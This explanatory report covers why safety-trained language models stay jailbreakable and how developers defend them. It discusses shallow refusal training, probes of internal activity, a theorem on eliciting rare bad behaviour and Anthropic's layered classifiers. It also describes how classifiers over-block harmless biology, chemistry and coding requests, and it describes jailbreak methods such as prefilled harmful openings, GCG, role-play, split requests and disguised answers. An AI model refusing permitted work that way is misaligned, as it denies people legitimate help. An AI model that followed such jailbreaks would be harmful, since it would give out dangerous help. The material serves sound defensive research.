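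Qi and colleagues tested how the first tokens of an answer affect the rest of it. Without safety training, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. This fell to 2.1% when the researchers began its answer with a short apology and the start of a refusal. For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. When they began the safety-trained Llama 2's answer with the first tokens of a harmful one, it produced harmful output on 42.1% of the instructions with five tokens and 57.0% with forty.

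Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example answers do not start explaining how to commit a burglary and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's own answers. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes it for continuing one.

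Shallow training helps to explain why automated search can succeed with a simple target. GCG searches for tokens that make an agreeable opening more likely, and the model then continues from that opening. Shallow training also helps to explain why sampling many answers under unusual settings sometimes produces a harmful one, since only the opening has to go wrong. It explains less about attacks in which the model never starts to refuse, as may happen with an unfamiliar cipher. The two models are small and old, and the pattern may not hold for models trained differently.

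### Evidence from inside the models

When a model answers a disguised harmful request, it may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. The output doesn't show which happened, but recent studies of models' internal activity suggest that the second happens at least sometimes.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted the markers that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. At those markers, they read the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers it computes at each token. A simple linear detector could use these states to distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones, and the distinction became clearer as the answer went on. The signal was much weaker at the answer's ordinary tokens. A model can therefore continue a harmful answer even though a usable warning is available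 in its hidden states.

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, give a mathematical account of how harm and refusal can come apart. They treat a prompt as a point in a continuous space and look for directions in which the attacker could move it. A useful direction makes the model more likely to answer but leaves its reading of the request as harmful unchanged. In slightly simplified notation, each such direction is

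R = P(J*Y)

Y is the direction in the model's final hidden state that runs from refusing to answering. J* converts Y into the input change that has the most effect along it. P then removes any part of that change that would alter the model's representation of the request as harmful, leaving R. If refusal depended only on harmful meaning, R would be zero. If R is not zero, some input change shifts the model towards answering without making the request look less harmful.

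Chen, Liu and Cao prove that R is a sum of contributions from different parts of the network. Several come from fixed features of the design, such as the steps that rescale the hidden states and the connections that carry them past a layer. Training cannot simply set those contributions to zero. The attention and feed-forward layers would have to cancel them, but those layers also produce the model's answers to harmless questions. They conclude that, if their assumptions hold, removing every such direction involves a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

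The main difficulty is that real prompts are made of separate tokens, so a direction in the continuous space may not correspond to any text a user could type. A nonzero R can also be too small to matter. The paper's experiments on actual jailbreaks are therefore important evidence. Across several models and attacks, the shift from refusing to answering lay largely along the part of R that comes from the final layer. In the theory, this part represents refusal behaviour that the harmful meaning of the request does not explain.

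Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, tried to detect jailbreaks from the same kind of internal activity. They ran jailbreak prompts and benign prompts through eight small open models and compressed the hidden states into a few underlying patterns. The two kinds of prompt formed clearly separate clusters. They then used a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety behaviour, so that the model's own refusals would not affect the result. For each prompt, they skipped the layers whose activity most resembled a jailbreak. This blocked 78% of the jailbreak attempts and left the model's behaviour intact on 94% of the benign prompts.

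Kadali and Papalexakis caution that a layer that separates the two kinds of prompt does not necessarily cause the jailbreak. Similar clusters appeared across the eight models, even though three had no instruction or safety training, so the detector may be picking up the unusual style of jailbreak prompts more than any conflict over whether to refuse. It would still be useful to a defender, but it might miss a plainly written jailbreak.

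These results show that the warning signs are often present inside the model, which weakens any claim that safety training must fail because the model lacks information. A better training method might connect those signs to refusal.

### A theorem about rare behaviour

A developer might hope to make harmful behaviour so rare that no prompt can bring it out. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, rarity is not enough. They describe a model as a weighted mixture of two sources of text:

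P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone has entered a prompt. Safety training makes α small. A prompt s then changes the balance, much as evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses:

odds of P₋ after the prompt = α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

If the prompt is text that P₋ would be far more likely to produce than P₊, the odds of P₋ rise.

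The theorem has three main assumptions. First, every sentence has a true behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good). Second, the bad component, P₋, has a weight above zero, and its average score is no higher than some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. Third, the two components remain distinguishable, meaning that each new sentence from P₋ adds on average more than a fixed amount β to the logarithm of the odds in favour of P₋, however many sentences it has already produced.

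Under these assumptions, for any small number ε above zero, there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε. The theorem guarantees one with a length of

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences. The logarithm of 1/α matters most here, because it grows very slowly as α shrinks.

An example with invented numbers shows how slowly the number of tokens an attacker needs grows as the bad component becomes rarer. Suppose that the component starts with a weight of one in a million and that each token the attacker adds multiplies the odds in its favour by e^0.5, or about 1.65. (Wolf and colleagues count in sentences, but tokens make the steps easier to follow.) After n tokens, the odds are about e^(0.5n) divided by a million. They become even when 0.5n equals the natural logarithm of a million, which is 13.8, so 28 tokens are enough, roughly the length of one long sentence.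 After 40 tokens, the odds are about 485 to 1. If more training made the bad component a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only 14 more tokens to reach even odds.

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common precautions. If the developer adds a well-behaved system prompt before the user's text, the length at which some attack is guaranteed to work grows in proportion to the system prompt's length. If the developer generates several answers and shows only the best-behaved one, that length grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies count as evidence for P₊, so the attacker has to write more to overcome them.

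Wolf and colleagues also tried the method on Llama 2 13B chat. Since nobody knows how to extract the bad component from a real model, they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used its text as the prompt. A few sentences were enough to turn the original model's behaviour, and a curve fitted to the results put the turning point at about three. The same experiment on the model before safety training gave a β about a fifth as large. This suggests that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out, though they leave this as a conjecture.

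The theorem does not show that every real model has a jailbreak for every harmful request. Any model can be written mathematically as a mixture of two components, but the theorem also assumes that one of them behaves badly after every prompt and never becomes hard to distinguish from the other. No one has shown that a current model contains such a component for behaviours such as giving instructions for making a weapon. The experiments covered milder behaviours, such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration.

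The theorem also concerns the score of the next sentence, and a model can produce a very bad sentence without giving a long, correct and usable answer. No prompt can extract knowledge that a model lacks. The proof also does not give an attacker a practical way to find the prompt, since it relies on drawing text from the bad component itself, although the fine-tuned copy served as a fair substitute. The result is best read as a warning that testers who never see a behaviour in a million ordinary conversations still know little about whether a short, deliberately chosen prompt can produce it.

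Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist and the first author of its report on attacks against AI systems, argues more broadly in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. His proof uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem, but it does not seem to establish this. It constructs a statement that no checker can verify, namely that every program that outputs a certain prompt is longer than a certain length. That statement concerns the prompt's complexity and leaves open whether the prompt is harmful or whether a filter would block it. A filter that rejects everything would stop all jailbreaks, so a sound impossibility proof needs a condition on what the model must still answer. Chen, Liu and Cao's trade-off at least has this form.

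Vassilev also points out, independently of the proof, that current models accept prompts so long that nobody could test every possible one. He recommends continually searching for new adversarial prompts and updating the guardrails to cover them, which makes attacks harder but not impossible.

### Training on attacks

The best objection to the first premise is that developers can add each new jailbreak to the finite training sample and use research on why jailbreaks work to choose better examples.

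Qi and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 7B. They wrote 256 training examples in which the answer starts harmfully and then changes to a refusal, and mixed them with ordinary questions to preserve the model's other behaviour. The table shows the percentage of harmful instructions on which each attack succeeded.

| Attack | Test set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | HEx-PHI | 42.1 | 2.8 |
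| First 40 tokens supplied | HEx-PHI | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG | HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG | AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Unusual sampling settings | HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Unusual sampling settings | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |

This is a large improvement for so few examples, and the model lost little general helpfulness. Its win rate against an older model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. But the retraining protected less well against attacks that did not resemble the new examples. Supplying a harmful opening, which is almost exactly what the examples depict, nearly stopped working, while GCG, which searches for new inputs, still succeeded on almost a fifth of the instructions.

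*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages can also make refusals deeper. The researchers compared it with standard direct preference optimisation, a common way to train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Across three models, the staged method suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 9.0 with the staged method and 3.3 with the standard one, so the gain extended beyond the opening. But the unsafe answers came from the same distribution as the training data, so this measurement mainly shows greater depth on familiar requests.

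Training against one kind of attack can leave others open. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, and they cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. It also refused a harmless control question placed inside one of the role-plays, so the training had produced a false positive, a harmless request that the safeguard blocks. The researchers' other methods still got an answer to every harmful request in the smaller test set.

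Xu and colleagues observe that developers have to repeat safety fine-tuning for each model, which takes computing power, expertise and good data. Even so, training on a wide range of attacks can greatly reduce how often attacks succeed. The training still covers only a sample of possible attacks, but this matters less as the sample comes to represent more of what attackers do.

### Reasoning about the policy

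Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and a developer can train them to consider there what the safety policy requires. This is probably the most serious objection to the second premise. If the model first restates a poem or an encoded message in plain words, its refusals only have to work on the plain version instead of generalising to every disguise. The reasoning also puts more text between the prompt and the answer, so a refusal need not depend on the first few tokens.

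The results so far support part of this. Cisco tested Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning setting on and off, and found it harder to jailbreak with reasoning on, especially in conversation. OpenAI's o1-mini, which also reasons before it answers, resisted most of the attacks that Xu and colleagues compared, but ReNeLLM and ActorBreaker succeeded on more than half the requests. None of these tests separates the effect of reasoning about a policy from that of reasoning in general.

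There are two reasons to expect some failures to remain. The first is that the model produces its reasoning from the same prompt the attacker wrote, so the prompt can mislead the reasoning as well as the answer. The second is an analogy with Wolf and colleagues' theorem, which does not cover reasoning models. In the theorem's terms, well-behaved reasoning would add evidence for P₊, as polite replies do in a conversation, and the attacker would need more text to outweigh it. This suggests that reasoning could make attacks harder but not impossible.

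The second reason is that a policy often depends on facts the model cannot check. For example, whether the model should help test a computer network for weaknesses depends on who is asking and whether the owner has agreed. An attacker can lie about these facts, and sound reasoning from them will then lead to the wrong answer. Careful reasoning can recognize a disguised harmful request because the harmful meaning is still in the text, but it cannot detect a harmful intention if the prompt contains no sign of one.

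### Larger models

Wei and colleagues argue that scale alone will not solve the problem. More data and more parameters do not remove the conflict between objectives, and every new ability, such as reading another cipher, is one more that safety training has to cover. Larger and more capable models might still generalise their refusals better, as they do other skills, and the paper's own data are mixed. GPT-4 was weaker than GPT-3.5 Turbo against Base64 but stronger against role-play, where the most successful prompt worked on 75% of requests, compared with 97% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

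The later results do not show a simple relationship between a model's size and its resistance to jailbreaks either. In the poetry tests, the small GPT-5 nano resisted every hand-written poem, while the much more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted none. Fable 5.1 was also weaker than its predecessor against single persuasive messages. How a developer trains a model seems to matter at least as much as how large or new it is.

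In *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) added exits that let a model answer after only some of its 32 layers, then attacked each exit with GCG on two sets of 50 harmful requests. With all its layers, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 28% of the requests in each set. At the earliest exit, after layer 15, the rates were 4% and 2%. The rates for Llama 2 7B fell much less, from 44% and 54% at full depth to 36% and 46% at the earliest exit.

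This does not show that larger models are easier to jailbreak, because using fewer layers of a model is not the same as training a smaller one. The shortened Llama 3 was also much less capable than the full model, scoring 31% compared with 62% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing would give 25%. Some of its resistance may come from being unable to follow the request. The experiment illustrates a problem with judging any safeguard by refusals alone, since a model can appear safe because it understands too little to do harm.

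Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. This applies to classifiers as well as to training. For example, if the model can read Base64 but the classifier cannot, the classifier cannot tell that an encoded request is harmful, and the model can still answer it.

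## Safeguards added around the model

A classifier that screens a chat model's prompts and answers does not respond to users itself, so its training avoids the conflict between rewarding helpfulness and rewarding safety. Developers can retrain it without changing the model, and they can make it strict about one subject, such as chemical weapons, without making the model more reluctant to discuss others. They still have to choose how many harmless requests it may block to catch the harmful ones.

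Classifiers are usually one safeguard among several. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an overview of practice among large AI developers, describes attempts to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. However, some of the biology a filter would remove also helps people develop vaccines, and a user can supply missing knowledge in the prompt. Developers therefore also control what the finished model receives, what it sends back and who may use it. These controls work only while the developer runs the model.

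### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trains classifiers from a written list of rules, which it calls a constitution. The rules name both forbidden content, such as help with purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted content, such as school chemistry. A model without safety training writes example requests and answers for each rule. Software then translates, rewords and disguises the examples, partly with known jailbreak techniques, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on the results. To cover a new danger, the developer changes the rules and generates new examples.

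The 2025 design has two classifiers. One reads the prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it, estimating after each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system stops the answer there instead of waiting for the end, because users see the text as it appears.

To test a prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. It invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and an answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

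None of the 113 reports that participants submitted answered all ten questions. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, the most successful participant answered six across all their reports. These scores may overstate the attackers' success, because the best reports mostly relied on rewording questions until they looked harmless or on drawing out very long answers that scored points through length. A software error made one report seem to contain a universal jailbreak by letting up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

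The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. No company could sell a product that refused so often, so the bounty showed only that a very strict system can resist thousands of hours of attack. Anthropic then trained classifiers that needed less computation, using a larger list of permitted content and a new constitution about chemical weapons. With these classifiers, the system blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% without them. They increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The paper's abstract reports both the 3,000 hours of attack and the 0.38-point increase, but the bounty participants attacked only the prototype, not the later system with the low refusal rate.

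### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing exposed two weaknesses in the 2025 design. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through harmless material so that the first classifier missed it. An attacker could also have the model disguise its answer, which the second classifier then misclassified because it did not receive the prompt. Such disguises make the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of graduate-level science questions, one disguise cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. The difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

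Anthropic's remedy was a single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. This cost half as much again to run, so the researchers looked for ways to use it less often. In the final design, a linear probe of the model's internal activity screens every exchange. The model has already computed that activity, so the probe costs almost nothing. If its score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two scores:

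z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The probe can use a low threshold for suspicion because it only passes exchanges on for a second check and does not refuse them. Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic during December 2025. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

The next table compares the designs. A high-risk vulnerability here is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

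| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming attempts | Traffic refused (%) | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 | 100 |
| One classifier reading both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 | 3.5 |

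The clearest improvement is that the final system uses less compute. Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in their abstract, measured against the compute-heavy single classifier, but the reduction is about 29-fold when measured against the older pair. They also compare the final refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, although their own rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The final system refused slightly more traffic than the two designs before it.

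The evidence that it resists jailbreaks better is weaker because the counts are small. At the oldest design's rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. If discoveries came at random, they would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The bounties also tested safeguards on different models and did not all use the same questions or payments.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Bounty participants had also failed to find one for the design with a small classifier followed by a larger one, but experts outside the bounty found one with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty without a winner is therefore some evidence that a universal jailbreak is hard to find, but only weak evidence that none exists.

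### The cost of false positives

Harmful requests are rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks can be harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every million requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It blocks 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. Only one blocked request in 54 is harmful, so a provider that closed an account after a single block would mostly punish innocent customers.

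A stricter threshold blocks more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. If the same classifier could catch 99% of harmful requests by wrongly blocking 1% of harmless ones, it would stop four more harmful requests and block about 5,000 more harmless ones, or 1,250 for each. That might still be justified if the four requests concerned a biological weapon, but not if they asked for rude poems. The right threshold depends on how much harm a missed request can do, which accuracy figures don't measure.

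Average refusal rates also don't show which users are most affected. A classifier for chemical weapons may interrupt a chemist every day while rarely affecting a poet. Sharma and colleagues found that their affordable classifiers increased refusals more noticeably on harmless chemistry questions than on general traffic.

### Claude Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic released a new model in two versions in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other subjects. Claude Mythos 5 lacks some of these classifiers and is available only to vetted partners. For Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic divides requests into four categories by how much they would help attackers and defenders.

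| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that existing tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
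| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, though some blocks will occur |

The boundary between the first two categories is less sharp than it appears in the table. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as methods for evading security software, but prohibits them because attackers gain much more from them.

The precaution in the third category is the safety margin, which blocks any request that doesn't look very clearly safe. A wider margin catches more of the dangerous requests that look innocent. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets only slightly past the classifier reaches material in the margin rather than the capabilities Anthropic most wants to withhold. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch and expected the extra false positives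 to frustrate users.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, praised Claude Fable 5 but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", as Fortune (2026) reported. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions triggered them. Anthropic had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the whole release by weeks or months.

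In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, the new classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology requests. It now lets through most questions about lab results or symptoms but still diverts those about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists cannot use the model for much of their work. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but gives no figure for how many it misses, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the reduction came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a more permissive one.

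Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, because the model was more capable at cyber tasks. Yet the company reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. This is possible if the classifier has become better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. The classifier still interrupts users more often than the safeguards on Claude Opus 5, a less restricted model.

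### Weaker models, vetted users and stored records

A developer can reduce the harm from false positives by sending blocked requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. At launch, when a classifier on Fable 5 flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the system told the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A student whose innocent question about cells was flagged would still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one. Because Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests of cyber skill, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The arrangement is safe only if the weaker model can't do serious damage with the requests it receives.

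Vetting users helps when the right answer depends on who is asking, because no classifier can verify that from the text. Anthropic therefore gives Mythos 5, without the cyber safeguards, to selected defenders and providers of critical infrastructure. It also planned a programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. This access reduces false positives for the people most affected by them, but checking applicants takes time, and independent researchers may find it harder to qualify than employees of a large company. A vetted user can also misuse the access, as can anyone who obtains that user's password.

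Providers can monitor traffic after the fact to look for patterns that no single exchange reveals. Anthropic requires every business customer of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to let it keep their traffic for 30 days. It says it will not train models on this data and will log all human access to it. The records help it find new jailbreaks, attacks spread over many requests, and false positives. But Anthropic also holds customers' confidential material for that month, which some customers may be unable to accept.

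Repeated blocks can be much better evidence of misuse than a single one. With the invented classifier above, someone who sends 100 harmful requests triggers about 95 blocks, while a typical user triggers about one block per 200 harmless requests. A reviewer who sees dozens of blocks on one account therefore has good reason to look closer. But a penetration tester would produce a similar record in an ordinary working week, so the reviewer still needs to know who the customer is.

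### Retraining on a reported bypass

Developers can also train a classifier to recognise a reported jailbreak. Anthropic did this in June 2026 for the Fable 5 bypass that the Amazon researchers had reported. It had a new classifier ready in less than three weeks, while a US export-control order kept the model offline. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

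That side effect is hard to avoid, because a classifier trained to block a request so close to ordinary programming will also learn to block similar harmless requests. A developer that responds to every report this way will slowly make the product worse unless it later refines what the classifier blocks. Fast retraining also helps only against techniques that someone reports. Anthropic opened a submission programme for Fable 5 partly to get more reports, and Sharma and colleagues recommend monitoring for new jailbreaks as well as fixing known ones quickly.

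### When layers fail together

Developers often justify several imperfect safeguards by comparing them to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. Suppose that an attack has to get past three layers and that each one misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, all three miss

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1% of attacks. If they all miss the same attacks, the three together still miss 10%, and the second and third layers add nothing.

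Even a small overlap in the attacks that the layers miss invalidates the calculation. If 5% of attacks use a disguise that no layer recognises, and each layer misses about 5.3% of the rest, each layer still misses 10% overall. But about 5% of attacks now get past all three, fifty times the 0.1% expected if the layers failed independently. Testing each layer separately would show the same 10% miss rate in both cases, which is a good reason to follow the Frontier Model Forum's advice to test safeguards in combination as well as individually.

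Classifiers that one company trains on the same examples are unlikely to fail independently, since an unfamiliar disguise may get past them all. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts by human testers, the scores of the probe and a separate classifier were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The probe was trained on the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from its use of the model's internal activity instead of the text. The scores were still somewhat correlated, so multiplying the two miss rates would likely understate how many attacks get past both. Vetting is likely to be more independent, because it does not depend on how the user words a request.

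Sharma and colleagues assume independent steps in a simple model of a long scientific process. Their best participant got detailed answers to six of ten questions, so they give an attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps of a ten-step process would then be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real steps are not independent, because a technique that works on one question probably has a better than average chance of working on the next. The model therefore probably overstates the protection, and the researchers present it only as an illustration.

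The way the layers are connected affects both false positives and missed attacks. If any of three layers can block a request and each wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests, together they may block up to 1.5%. Anthropic's classifier instead checks only the exchanges that the probe passes on to it. This keeps false positives and costs low, but an attack that the probe misses never reaches the classifier. The probe therefore has to be sensitive, even if 99 of every 100 exchanges it passes on are acceptable.

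Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested combinations more broadly, with 15 defences and 19 published attacks. After discarding defences and combinations that made a model noticeably worse at ordinary requests, they tried the rest against five of the more effective attacks. No defence was best in every case, but well-chosen combinations stopped many attacks with little loss of usefulness. The study covers only single-message attacks, so it does not show whether the same combinations would stop gradual escalation over several turns.

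### Attackers who adapt

Published defences often fail once testers adapt their attacks to them. Anthropic describes breaking its cyber safeguards for Fable 5 as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", and says that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible. Participants in an external bounty programme found no universal jailbreak of those safeguards in over 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards one in a short initial trial.

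A safeguard can be worth having even if someone can eventually break it. Anthropic says it aims to make the remaining jailbreaks so slow and difficult that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. Each failed attempt takes the attacker time and leaves a record, and a successful one may reveal a technique that the developer can then block. Bank vaults work on the same principle, since their walls delay a thief until the police respond to the alarm.

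Detecting a jailbreak after it has been used helps more against some harms than others. A criminal who wants to attack thousands of companies needs the jailbreak to keep working, so detecting it after the first few attacks still prevents most of the damage. Someone who needs only one dangerous answer has it as soon as the model gives it, and closing their account later cannot take it back. The difficulty of finding a jailbreak also offers less protection once its discoverer publishes it, because others can then use it with little effort until the developer responds.

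## Measuring how well a model resists

A developer that wants to make jailbreaks slow and costly to find needs some way to measure whether it has succeeded. Most tests report an attack success rate:

attack success rate = number of successes / number of trials

An attack success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once in several attempts. Suppose a tester tries 100 requests ten times each, and 30 of them get one harmful answer each. The success rate is 3% of attempts but 30% of requests, so a headline that gives only "the attack success rate" could mean either.

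### What the rate depends on

The choice of requests can change the result even without a jailbreak. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) put 360 harmful requests to four models in plain words, ten times each. Half of the requests had an obviously harmful purpose, and Grok 4.5 answered none of these. The other half asked for dangerous technical details without stating a purpose, and Grok answered 15 of those 180 at least once, which a test made up only of obvious requests would have missed.

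Errors by the judge also distort the rate. Timm and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini score each answer for compliance, for relevance and for how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer had to pass on all three to count as a success. People on the team then labelled 600 answers by hand. The automated judge had wrongly passed 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If those errors fell evenly on all attacks, then for a true success rate t the judge would report

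0.764t + 0.023(1 − t)

With such a judge, the measured success rate would be 2.3% for an attack that never worked and only 58% for one that worked on 75% of requests. The strongest models would therefore look slightly worse than they are, and the weakest would look much better.

The number of tries often matters most. If an attack has a chance p of working on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

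1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If tries are independent, an attack with a 1% chance per try has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. But independence is a strong assumption. A 1% rate could also mean that the attack always works on one request in a hundred and never on the rest, in which case repeating it gains nothing. Testers can tell these cases apart only by repeating each request and reporting the results for each one separately. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), an article on the International AI Safety Report, gives a success rate of about 50% for prompt injection when attackers get ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, a tester who allowed only one would have reported about 7%.

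In 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, manually tested whether persistence could get four popular chatbots to help plan an attack. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* reports that all four refused at first, but each produced a plan in under 12 hours, after the investigators had tried role-play, encoding, disguised purposes and gradual escalation. A test that stopped at the first refusal would have recorded no successful jailbreaks. The office did not disclose which company's chatbot produced which plan, so buyers cannot use the result to choose between them.

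A successful jailbreak may also be of little use to the attacker. Some disguises make a model less accurate, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable, but they did not check whether the answers in their own test were correct. Their labellers, who were not experts in weapons or biology, counted a technical answer as a success if it was specific enough for an expert to check. Their success rates therefore measure how often a model gave a detailed and relevant answer, which could still be wrong. Severity scales deal with how much harm a correct answer could do.

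### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that also does red-teaming for leading AI companies, published a leaderboard that compares developers' safeguards under the same attacks. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 techniques for it, taking most from papers, code repositories and online forums and developing a few in house. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for example inside a document that the model has to complete. Another 21 support the request, for example with a persona or invented examples of compliance, 17 change its form, and 6 are fixed follow-up messages. The team adapted the public techniques because it expected providers to have blocked widely shared prompts.

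Combining these techniques gives more than 100 million possible attacks. A program drew 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 from techniques that tend to work in practice. FAR.AI ran all 1,500 against each model in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

To save money, it tested each attack in stages. An attack first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, and then on at least 12 of 24 others. It then tested the attacks that passed both stages on the domain's full set of 72 requests. An attack that succeeded on at least 54 of these (75%) counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. The table counts attacks that reached this threshold in at least one domain.

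| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert had not tuned the attacks to either model, and both sets of attacks worked best in much the same domains. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made attacks on the same weak points more effective but did not reveal new ones.

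The leaderboard tests the whole service, including any filters around the model. When the team sent its requests to Claude Fable 5 in plain words, the service rejected every one before the model generated an answer, so Fable 5's perfect score is weak evidence of how well its safety training works. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the service rejected most of the plain biology and cyber requests this way, but at most a fifth of those in any other domain. In those other domains, the model's own refusals probably accounted for more of its resistance.

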